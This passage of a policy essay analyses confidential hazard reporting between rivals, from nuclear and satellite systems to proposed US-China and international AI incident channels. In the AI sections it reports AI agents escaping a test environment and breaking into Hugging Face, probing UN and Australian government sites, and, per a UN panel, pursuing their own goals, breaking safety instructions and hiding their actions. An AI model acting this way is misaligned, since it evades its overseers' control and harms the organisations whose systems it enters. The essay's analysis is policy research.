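Countries send few reports. The database held about 4,300 in 2020, and countries were adding around 80 a year (a little over two each), down from 231 in 1985. The fall could mean safer reactors, more selective coordinators or less candour, and the Nuclear Energy Agency warns against using the count to measure safety. The system is still active. The agency's *Discussing incident reporting systems* describes a 2025 meeting where national representatives gave more than 20 presentations on recent events. But the review of 2015 to 2017 found events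 much like those of earlier years, which suggests that plants had not always acted on the lessons shared with them, a problem that also arose with the crowded skies over Washington.

### When a state has to give notice

A separate treaty, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, covers accidents that could harm other countries. Governments adopted it in September 1986, after the Chernobyl explosion that April. The Soviet government had said nothing in public about the explosion until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later. Under the convention, a state must immediately tell the countries that might be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. This duty applies when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and threaten safety there.

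The convention and the IRS work in almost opposite ways:

| | Reporting system (IRS) | Early Notification Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Is reporting compulsory? | No | Yes, for releases that could endanger another country |
| What does it cover? | Faults, near misses and accidents with lessons for others | Accidents with a release, or a likely one |
| How fast is it? | Weeks to months | Immediate |
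| Who hears? | Authorised users in member countries | Countries that may be affected, and the IAEA |

Neither uses the IAEA as a mediator in the theory's sense. Under the convention, the IAEA simply passes the notice on. A state can mark some details as confidential, but it can't ask the IAEA to send the warning itself to only some of its neighbours some of the time.

Neighbouring countries can check a state's report by measuring radiation themselves. The IAEA (2019) described a system that supports the convention by collecting readings from monitoring stations, and 39 countries were supplying routine data at the time. A state that denied a large release would probably be found out within days. The convention is therefore closer to models in which a sender can withhold evidence but not fake it than to models of cheap talk. It is much less useful for a danger that leaves no trace outside the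 building.

If the host of a reporting system does not check or filter reports, a country can also use them to accuse another. The IAEA hosts a public website where national authorities post nuclear and radiation events and remain responsible for what they post. In April 2026, Iran's regulator used it to report that the United States and Israel had struck a steel factory containing radioactive sources (IAEA, 2026). Other countries may well have wanted to know about the sources, but the entry also publicized Iran's complaint internationally, and readers could not tell from the entry alone which purpose mattered more.

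The IAEA also keeps a database on nuclear and radioactive material that has been lost, stolen or trafficked. States report voluntarily, and the IAEA limits access to protect information they share in confidence, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2025, 34 of the 145 participating states reported 236 incidents, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). The other 111 may have had nothing to report, may not have noticed a theft or may have chosen not to report one.

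### Competing satellite operators

The Space Data Association comes closest to the mediator's basic procedure, in which competitors report in private and receive advice based on what the others have reported. The satellite companies Inmarsat, Intelsat and SES founded it in 2009, the year an American communications satellite and a dead Russian one collided over Siberia.

Outsiders can track a satellite by radar and telescope, but only its operator knows what manoeuvres are planned. If two operators keep their plans secret, they may move their satellites into the same place. Some operators therefore send their orbits and planned manoeuvres to a common data centre, under agreements that restrict how the data can be used. The centre compares the paths and warns the operators when two satellites will pass too close.

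The members compete for customers, but they all want to avoid collisions, which would destroy their own satellites as well as their rivals'. An operator that sent in a false orbit would get false warnings and might miss a real one. Each member therefore has an interest in reporting honestly, and the centre has no need to make its advice less precise. Members do worry that a competitor might learn where they plan to move a satellite, and hence which market they mean to serve. The association deals with this concern about secrecy, which is separate from doubts about members' honesty.

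Some operators, particularly military ones, won't share their orbits even with a data centre that keeps them confidential. Secure computation, the family of cryptographic methods that can replace a mediator, could let these operators calculate the risk of a collision without showing their orbits to anyone. Hemenway, Welser and Baiocchi proposed this use in a 2014 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

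One method starts by splitting each number into random parts. Suppose one coordinate of a satellite's position is 42. The operator could send 17 to one computer, 91 to a second and 34 to a third. The parts add up to 142, and dropping the hundreds leaves 42. Any two parts are not enough to narrow down the coordinate, because the missing part could be any number from 0 to 99. If a second operator splits its coordinate in the same way, each computer can subtract one part from the other, and the three results add up to the distance between the satellites along that axis. Multiplication is harder because the computers have to exchange masked messages, and calculating a collision probability also requires square roots and exponentials.

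Kamm and Willemson showed in *Secure floating point arithmetic and private satellite collision analysis* (2015) that three computers could carry out the whole calculation in this way, provided that they follow the instructions and don't pool their data. In *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (2016), Hemenway, Lu, Ostrovsky and Welser presented a method that two operators can use without helper computers. It protects each operator even if the other departs from the instructions.

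Both methods keep the inputs secret and give the correct answer for whatever orbits the operators enter, but they can't detect a false orbit. That matters little for satellites, since an operator that enters a false orbit endangers itself. But a state that wanted to slow its rival down could enter a false fault at no risk to itself. The answer can also reveal information about the inputs. An operator that learns there is a high risk of collision at noon on Tuesday knows roughly where the other satellite will be at that time.

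### Intelligence that states share only in confidence

The best evidence that confidentiality changes what rival states report comes from intelligence about nuclear weapons programmes. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) describes a state that has discovered another state's secret violation. It wants to expose the violation, but the evidence might reveal a spy, an intercepted telephone line or how sharp its satellite photographs are, and the accused state could then close off that source. A state may therefore say nothing even when it has proof.

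Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can solve this problem if it can receive the evidence, analyse it and act on it without spreading it. Their main case is the IAEA. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from the agency. The agency then became more willing to use intelligence from governments and better at protecting it. At a closed session in February 1993, its governing board viewed American satellite photographs of suspected waste sites in North Korea, and then demanded access to the sites. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

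To test the argument more widely, Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence that states had disclosed to the IAEA and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The rise in sharing bears more directly on the argument. The end of the Cold War, the shock of Iraq and the start of tougher inspections in the early 1990s might also have discouraged governments from building secret facilities. Even the rise in sharing could partly reflect new alarm about proliferation, so I put more weight on its direction than on its size.

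In their 2020 book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson extend the argument to war crimes trials and to disputes over trade and foreign investment. In the economic cases, the secrets often belong to companies, which fear that evidence given in a dispute will reach their competitors.

They also point out that confidential sharing gives well-informed states quiet influence, because they choose which violations the organisation hears about. This is the problem of a biased sender again, and secrecy makes it worse because the accused state can't easily answer evidence it hasn't seen. The IAEA protects itself by checking what it is told, which a mediator with no other source of information could not do. In early 2003 the United States gave the agency documents that appeared to show that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, and the agency concluded within weeks that they were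 forgeries.

These reports also differ from the warnings in the earlier models. A state that gives intelligence to the IAEA exposes someone else's secret, usually a rival's, whereas state A in the three-response game reports its own fault. Carnegie and Carson's evidence therefore supports the claim that states will tell a discreet organisation more than they would say in public, but it doesn't show that they would report their own failures to one.

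### Filtering reports without adding noise

These arrangements filter reports, pool them or remove names. None of them is known to add random noise on purpose:

| Arrangement | Who reports | From whom does it hide something? | How can the receiver check? | Rival states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Individuals, mostly pilots | The regulator | Inspect the airport, chart or aircraft | No |
| Reactor reports (IRS) | Governments | The public | Examine similar equipment | Yes |
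| Early Notification Convention | Governments | Nobody, for the warning itself | Measure radiation | Yes |
| Space Data Association | Satellite operators | Competitors | Track the satellites | Mostly firms |
| Intelligence given to the IAEA | Governments, about other states | The accused state and the public | Send inspectors | Yes |

InvestigateWest, in an older article on ASRS, reported that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20% of them. The analysts decide which reports deserve more work, so a sender can improve the odds of full processing by making a hazard sound serious, which would not work if reports were dropped at random.

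Existing bodies that handle confidential hazard reports have had little reason to randomize what they pass on, because the people who report to them either gain little from exaggerating or must expect someone to check.

Removing names works much better for pilots than it would for states. Among 10,000 reports a month, an account of a misread altimeter could have come from almost any pilot, but when only a few countries operate a technology, the technical details may identify the source. The International Reporting System for nuclear power plants doesn't try to hide its members from one another. It has kept rival governments reporting for four decades by collecting mainly reports of faults they can safely reveal to each other.

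## Where reports of AI incidents go today

When an AI system does something dangerous, its developer may tell the public, a regulator or the organisation it harmed, and the developer's government may tell other governments. As of late November 2026, none of the main arrangements used a neutral third party to pass confidential reports between rival states. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other directly, but that channel does not seem to be running yet.

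### The channel between Washington and Beijing

China confirmed in May 2026 that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with the United States, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. In September, American negotiators proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News. At their Washington summit later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for these notifications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

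The two governments published nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council announced the same channel for "AI incidents", although the White House had said that both leaders agreed to use the new name.

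The United States and China will have to agree on what an incident is. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House text does not define one. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the US-China AI dialogue more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The channel would let each government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models.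 He also warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide".

The Treasury released his remarks the next day. They included no start date for the channel and no explanation of how the governments would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert.

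Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel, and the action plan it mentions is for the relationship as a whole.

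NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared just after the meeting, before Washington had published its own account. Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The Shenzhen meeting added general support for cooperation and Bessent's spoken claim, but no published rules for the channel and no announcement that it had opened.

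If it does open, the two governments will talk to each other directly, since the published descriptions include no third party and no right to inspect. The descriptions also don't specify whether the governments would keep alerts secret from the public or from other countries.

### Two kinds of alert

The channel could carry two quite different messages, one of which is that an accident may look like an attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for alerts and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for hostile action.

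Suppose American AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company's network. Washington would want Beijing to know that it was an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the claim alone proves little. Technical details that help the company find and block the agents would be more convincing, since a deliberate attacker would be unlikely to supply them. The alert would also be more convincing if it arrived before the Chinese had noticed the break-in.

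The other message is that B's systems may share a fault that A has found in its own. B has to judge whether A just wants it to slow down, as in the three-response game. The public debate in September suggests this suspicion is strong in both capitals. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development of the most advanced models. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump dismissed fears that AI threatens human existence as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, while China's leaders and Chinese-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States win it.

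Both sides softened their language after that, and Amodei speaks for a company, not a government. Still, each side read a safety warning as a ploy to help the other, and a private alert from the rival government would face the same suspicion. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information but warned that distrust could hold back even those.

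### What the public learns

Rival governments have probably learned most of what they officially know about each other's AI incidents from public announcements. In July 2026, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents had probably done it.

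That order of events poses a problem for any reporting scheme. In the models of warnings, A already knows about the hazard and only has to decide what to say. Here the victim raised the alarm first, and for several days the developer could not have reported the incident as its own.

Other disclosures took longer. OpenAI told UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) that one of its models had targeted the agency's statistics website more than 16,000 times between April and June. The agency made this public only in late September, according to Arete News' *OpenAI 'rogue AI' incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026). UNCTAD said the model had obtained no confidential information, and it called for mandatory reporting. Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public files on a government health statistics site in June.

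A public announcement reaches a rival state at the same time as everyone else, so nobody needs to decide whether to trust the rival with it. It also tends to be easier to check than a private warning. Hugging Face, the UN agency and the Australian government could each compare OpenAI's account with their own records, and would have had reason to object if it was wrong. Outsiders have no such records of a fault that never leaves the laboratory. Until a fault is fixed, a developer is also unlikely to publish details that would show attackers how to exploit it.

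### Confidential reports to regulators

The European Union and California require developers to report some incidents in confidence. These laws matter for warnings between states because a government can't pass on what its companies haven't told it.

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice asks for a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. The Commission and EU countries may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, including those of rival states, only under an agreement that guarantees adequate protection.

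California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but state officials may send them to the federal government. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary with the developers' names removed, and that summary is all a foreign government would normally see.

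Neither law worked especially well for the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI. California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, probably because most of the incidents defined in SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the breach physically hurt nobody.

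OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the EU rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they have learned with the rest of the industry. The outside investigations of the breach were voluntary and limited in scope, and GovAI says they left important questions open.

GovAI recommends that the laws cover incidents that models cause during training, testing or use inside the company, as well as near misses. It also wants independent investigations of serious cases, records that developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to whoever is running it. Better tracing would help when a developer doesn't know its own agents are responsible. Developers would also have to plan how to fix each failure, and regulators would check that they had done so and make sure the lessons reached other companies.

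GovAI also recommends trying out "safe harbours", which would protect developers who report early and candidly, much as American pilots gain limited immunity by reporting their mistakes. Developers may well want such protection, since a company that expects the government to restrict its models over a fault has a reason to keep quiet about it. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

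Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Hugging Face case partly supports her, because OpenAI did tell the EU about the breach. But GovAI mostly criticises what happens after a regulator has been told, and the case supports that criticism. Even if all of GovAI's recommendations were adopted, the lessons would reach other developers only within a law's jurisdiction, and each government would still have to decide what to tell its rivals.

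### International reports and registries

Several groups now want an international body to collect incident reports. On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter proposing such a body for advanced AI systems with cyber capabilities. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, says the body would set standards for containing these systems and keep a registry of significant security incidents.

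The scientists want the registry to become public eventually, which implies that only some people could read it at first. Until then, someone would have to decide whether rival states could see its entries. If they could, a state or company filing a report would be informing its rivals directly. Otherwise, the body would have to choose what to tell those rivals and when.

In September, 22 national leaders, including those of Canada, Germany and Singapore, signed a similar proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister had launched. The signatories ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and ask UN members to explore a new international institution. According to Biometric Update, neither the United States nor China signed.

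Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards, with cross-border incident reporting as one of the first steps. He named distrust between countries as the obstacle. Starting with incident reports could work if countries choose what to report, as they do for nuclear power plants. It would be much harder if the first reports had to include whatever a rival most wanted to know.

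The UN already has a body that studies AI incidents, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly set it up in 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. In September 2026 the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face breach, which it introduced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, and pointed to incident reporting in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as a place to start.

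The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, and that independence would be useful in a go-between. The panel's job, though, is to write public assessments of non-military AI without prescribing policy. It can tell every government how it interprets a published incident, but it does not receive confidential reports from one state and advise a rival on them.

In 2025 the OECD published a common framework for describing AI incidents, so that different countries could collect comparable information. The framework does not oblige anyone to report, and whoever collects the reports decides who can read them. The OECD also runs a public database of incidents compiled from news coverage, so a rival state could read about an incident there only after journalists had reported it.

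### American opposition and China's position

Governments will next discuss these proposals at an informal meeting of the UN General Assembly on 15 December 2026, and then at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. The United States is likely to resist any proposal that would give an international body authority over AI. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said of the talks with China that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20, a group of major economies, not to govern AI. At the APEC summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but added that it needed watching.

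That position allows the channel with China, which creates no new authority. It might even allow a mediator with no power to give orders, but American officials have not said so, and they could object to any permanent international office that received reports about American companies.

China's public statements are warmer. Xi has called for continued dialogue and for both countries to guard against the misuse of AI, and in 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. But these statements are general and don't commit China to reporting its own incidents to an international body. Its absence from the leaders' call in September is a reason not to assume it would report them.

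### What a rival state would receive

| Arrangement | Who reports | Who can see the report | What a rival state receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China channel (agreed) | Each government, on its own models | The other government; wider access unclear | Whatever the sender chooses to say |
| Public disclosure | Developers, victims, researchers and government testers | Everyone | The same as everyone else |
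| EU AI Act | Developers | EU and national officials | Nothing without a confidentiality agreement |
| California's SB 53 | Developers and members of the public | State officials, and federal officials if the state shares it | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 |
| UN scientific panel | Nobody; the panel studies incidents | Everyone can read its briefs | The published briefs |
| OECD framework | Depends on who adopts it | Depends on who adopts it | Nothing automatically |
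| Scientists' registry (proposed) | Not settled | Eventually the public | Eventually, the public entries |

Governments could have an arrangement they haven't announced. Of the public arrangements, the EU's AI Office comes closest to receiving confidential reports from both the American and Chinese sides, because companies from either country have the same duty to report if they offer customers in Europe one of the most capable models. But only companies report to it, not governments, and only about incidents the law covers. The European Commission can also fine the companies that report to it, and it has no procedure for turning an American company's report into advice for the Chinese government.

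## Could an international AI incident body act as the mediator?

Nobody appears to have proposed an AI body that would filter warnings between rival states by a random rule. The idea is inferred from game theory, and the closest proposals have no such filter. A policy memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, would have each government report serious incidents within 48 hours, voluntarily and without penalties. An international institute might eventually run the system. The memo calls the reports confidential, but a working group of developers from both countries would review them, so each side would see the other's reports. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives its international body confidential reporting channels and backs them with inspections. *A U.S.-China Communication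 Channel on AI Incidents* favors direct contact instead, and describes a lightweight notification system between the two governments as a relatively achievable goal.

The case for using an incident body as a mediator rests on six premises:

1. Some AI hazards are partly shared between rivals, and the warned state cannot check them in time.
2. The warned state has more than two useful responses.
3. States or firms would tell a confidential body more than they would tell a rival.
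4. The body can keep to its rule when a true and grave report arrives.
5. Both rivals would believe the body, given who funds, hosts and staffs it.
6. Leaks, intelligence, company disclosures and a direct hotline would not undo the filter.

### Premise 1: a shared hazard that B cannot check in time

After the Hugging Face breach, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If a fault comes from a common training method, a rival that uses that method may well have it too. News of such faults spreads poorly even among companies. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) complain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that people report flaws affecting everyone to only one company.

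But B can often test software quickly. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes British government tests in which agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. If B's agents misbehaved at that rate, B would have a 95% chance of seeing it within about 35 runs and would hardly need a mediator. A fault that appeared once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs to find with the same confidence, and agents that hid their behaviour would be even harder to catch.

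B also needs some reason to think that A has found a fault at all. In the three-response game, B knows that A has found one and thinks it equally likely to be shared or local. In practice, A may have found nothing and could invent a fault to slow B down. An invented fault is as harmless to B as a local one, so B has to add the probabilities of the two.

Suppose that only 10 reports in 100 concern a shared fault. B will follow advice to take precautions only if at least a third of that advice concerns shared faults, so the mediator could give it after at most 20 of the 90 reports of local faults. A would get the precautions it wants less than a quarter of the time by honestly reporting a local fault, but every time by falsely reporting a shared one. A would therefore lie, even if the mediator sometimes advised B to halt instead. With these payoffs, a mediator can help only if B already puts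 the chance of a shared fault above 1/3.

The first premise is therefore most plausible when B can see that something has gone wrong in A's programme but would need weeks to find out why. The Hugging Face breach was public within days, but investigating its causes took much longer.

### Premise 2: more than two useful responses

A government that hears about a dangerous training fault could have its developers do any of the following:

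- test their own systems for the fault
- patch it, by retraining a model or adding a safeguard
- restrict a deployment to vetted users, or cut agents off from the internet
- pause a training run
- withdraw a model altogether

Some of the systems needed for partial restrictions exist. Biometric Update describes programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that check users' identities before giving them access to advanced capabilities, and can later revoke it.

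B has fewer options in practice. Testing takes so few resources that B will do it regardless of what it hears, and B can't patch a fault before finding it. For the first few weeks, B is probably choosing between pausing, restricting and carrying on. A mediator can't help either state if B has only two options, and B may lose the option of restricting if it has to act quickly, as Anthropic did in June when it had to switch two models off for everyone.

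Three responses are not enough if A would welcome a needless halt by its rival, as a country in a close race may. Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up with the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Beijing would probably suspect that Washington would welcome any Chinese pause.

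A might still regret causing a halt. If A says that both states have the fault, B and A's own public can ask why A hasn't halted too. A panic over a common training method could also scare customers away from A's developers. The second premise holds for the number of responses, but it is unclear whether A would regret a needless halt, and mediation fails if A would not.

### Premise 3: more candour with a confidential body

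The best support for this premise is Carnegie and Carson's evidence that states gave the IAEA more intelligence once it protected their secrets better. Companies also seem interested. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published a plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), drafted by contributors from Cisco, Nvidia, Hugging Face and other firms. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says the exchange would collect incidents and near misses in confidence and notify the organisations affected. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) argues that the law should guarantee confidentiality, because systems without that guarantee mostly gather incidents the press has already covered.

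But the governments may have little to report. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China's government has more authority over its companies but divides supervision among several agencies. The consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic systems that make major companies report serious incidents.

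Confidentiality alone may not persuade companies to report incidents. A reader commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an essay about SAFE by the former UN official Gabriel Accascina, noted that pilots report their mistakes partly to get limited immunity. Lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies the same after a summer in which agents escaped. The reader added that controllers can see an aircraft on radar even if the pilot reports nothing, but outsiders often learn of an AI failure only if the developer tells them. Accascina replied that a common record would be better than none. Any immunity could also be partial. Aviation regulators can still punish gross negligence and wilful misconduct, as Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* points out.

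Confidentiality would probably bring in more reports but would not make them more honest, and nobody has shown that states will report their own AI failures to an international body. A company might play down a fault that could lead its government to restrict a model, and the same government might then exaggerate the fault to slow a rival. Anonymous reporting, which the draft treaty would allow, would make this worse. State A could report the same hazard five times under different descriptions, and the body would make five random draws when it should make one.

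### Premise 4: keeping to the rule

In the model Arieli and colleagues use, the mediator has no interests of its own, so it can never gain by breaking its rule. The staff of an AI safety body would have joined to prevent accidents, so they would be tempted to pass on every true warning.

An audited machine that tossed the coin before anyone read the report would remove most of the temptation. But someone has to read the report to check whether A has already filed the same hazard in different words, and anyone who reads it could leak it. The body could postpone this check until B had acted, but A could then give its warning several chances to get through by rewording and refiling it.

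An office whose staff decide case by case would almost certainly break the rule eventually. An automated office might keep it, but no international organisation is known to have tried anything similar.

### Premise 5: a body both rivals would believe

None of the proposed AI bodies is an obvious host for such a mediator. OpenAI has backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). China would have to accept advice to slow down from an organisation led by the country it is trying to catch. SAFE's weakness is that governments would have too small a role. The draft invites government agencies to take part only as "non-controlling observers", as Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports, and Accascina found no international public institution in it. The UN would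 be easier for Beijing to accept but harder for Washington, which opposes global regulation of AI.

B need not be certain that the body is neutral, though. Under the more forgiving rule for the three-response game, the mediator advises a halt after 60% of "shared" reports and precautions after 75% of "local" ones. Suppose B fears that A secretly controls the body and will have it advise a halt every time. B should still follow advice to halt if it thinks the chance of this is 37.5% or less. If B thinks the chance is 50%, it should ignore the advice and take precautions.

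The draft treaty has one useful idea for getting below that level. Both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must approve its challenge inspectors. Rival governments could use the same double veto to choose the mediator's staff and auditors. They could also split its costs equally, because applying a rule to reports should cost much less than testing models. Even the main American agency for testing AI has an annual budget of only $15 million, according to Lee and Hedlin.

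Both rivals might believe a body set up in this way. Neither has yet asked for one.

### Premise 6: the other ways B could find out

GovAI notes that although several jurisdictions already require incident reports, the public has learned about recent AI incidents only from independent researchers, developers, hacked companies and government evaluators. How much these side channels matter for a mediator depends on who controls them.

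Accidental leaks are manageable if they are rare and their frequency is roughly known. Suppose the body forwards half of all warnings about shared faults, and one in five of the withheld warnings leaks before B acts. B then hears about 60% of shared faults. When B hears nothing, it puts the chance of a shared fault at 2/7 and carries on, which gives A a reason to raise false alarms. The body could prevent this by forwarding only 37.5% of warnings, so that B hears about half of shared faults once leaks are included. If leaks alone reveal more than half of the shared faults, the body cannot solve the problem by changing how many warnings it forwards.

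B's own spies do less damage. If they discover the truth equally often for shared and local faults, B draws the same conclusion as before when they find nothing. A also gains nothing by lying about a fault that B's spies have correctly identified.

Company disclosures fall in between. A developer under criticism has a reason to say that everyone in the industry has the same problem, so B should discount the claim. B should take the claim more seriously if the company also publishes a test that anyone can run.

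A hotline, such as the one Washington and Beijing have agreed to create, is much more dangerous to the scheme because A decides when to use it. A could call B whenever the mediator withheld a warning, which would be as damaging as the telephone call about a lost pigeon. The two governments might reserve the hotline for incidents that spread to the other's networks, where the receiver has its own records, and send suspected shared faults only to the mediator. But no agreement would stop a president from mentioning a fault in person, and The Straits Times reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December.

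The sixth premise fails while a hotline is open and B is willing to believe what it hears on it.

### Gambling with an emergency warning

Most people would think it wrong for an official to withhold a true warning about a lethal fault because of a coin toss. The World Health Organization's regulations likewise require a country to notify others of even a single case of smallpox or SARS. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) recommend similar automatic triggers for AI when three conditions hold: there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the source of the danger and the harm it does. Their triggers include theft of a model's weights, help with chemical or biological weapons, and a developer's loss of control over its system.

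Forwarding every warning would not make B believe more of them. In the three-response game with 50 shared faults, if B gets A's warnings directly, it takes precautions for all 50 and halts for none. With the 60% rule, it halts for 30 and takes precautions for the other 20. B relaxes its precautions only for some of the local faults, which its own systems don't have, so it never does less about a real danger than it would over the hotline.

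This reply assumes that direct warnings fail. In the first ten rounds of the Hong Kong experiment, 42% of shared faults led to a halt when players talked directly. If two governments could raise that rate above 60% by talking directly, the coin toss would leave some dangerous systems running that direct warnings would have stopped.

The models also leave out what happens after an accident, because they contain no voters and no next government. B's citizens would learn that an international office had known about the fault and had not given a clear warning. Their government might have had good reasons for agreeing to the rule, but it would struggle to explain them, and a single case could end the arrangement.

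An exception for emergencies, the natural compromise, would let A call every fault an emergency. The smallpox rule avoids this problem because a laboratory can test a sample. An AI exception would have to be limited to reports with evidence that others could check quickly, and those reports don't need a mediator.

The conflict with automatic triggers may be smaller than it looks. Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten real incidents and scenarios. They rated a case of an autonomous agent pursuing the wrong goals as an "alert", which is below the top category and calls for sharing information or offering support. A fault in a training method that an engineer found before it did any harm might get the same rating.

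### Choosing what to blur

The body could always pass on the warning and blur something else. The theorems give much less support to these gentler options.

| What the body blurs | What B receives | Do the theorems cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it passes the warning on | Advice that may not match A's report | Yes |
| The source | A warning with no sender's name | No; they assume B knows who the sender is |
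| The timing | The warning now or after a random delay | Only if a delayed warning comes too late to affect B's choice |
| Technical detail | A general description of the fault | Yes, but leaving details out gains nothing over direct talk |

Hiding the source is pointless with only two states, and can backfire with three. Suppose A and a third state, C, each report 100 faults to the body, half of them shared. C wants whatever B wants and tells the truth, while A always says "shared". If B sees which state sent each report, it ignores A, believes C and averages 2.5.

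When reports are anonymous, B sees 150 reports of a shared fault, of which 100 are true. That proportion is just high enough for B to halt. Because C is honest, B now acts on all of A's true warnings, but it also acts on A's 50 false ones, and B's average falls to 2.25. A's average rises from 1 to 1.5, so A has good reason to recommend anonymity.

Delay looks more promising. The body could deliver 60% of true warnings about shared faults at once and the rest on the day B's own tests are due to finish, and advise precautions in the meantime. B has to make its decision before then, so a late warning has the same effect on that decision as a lost one, and the usual results apply. Officials could truthfully promise never to withhold a warning for good, although B would learn nothing new from the late ones. But if the last delivery came well before the tests finished, B would treat further silence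 as proof that the fault was local and carry on. A would expect this and send false alarms.

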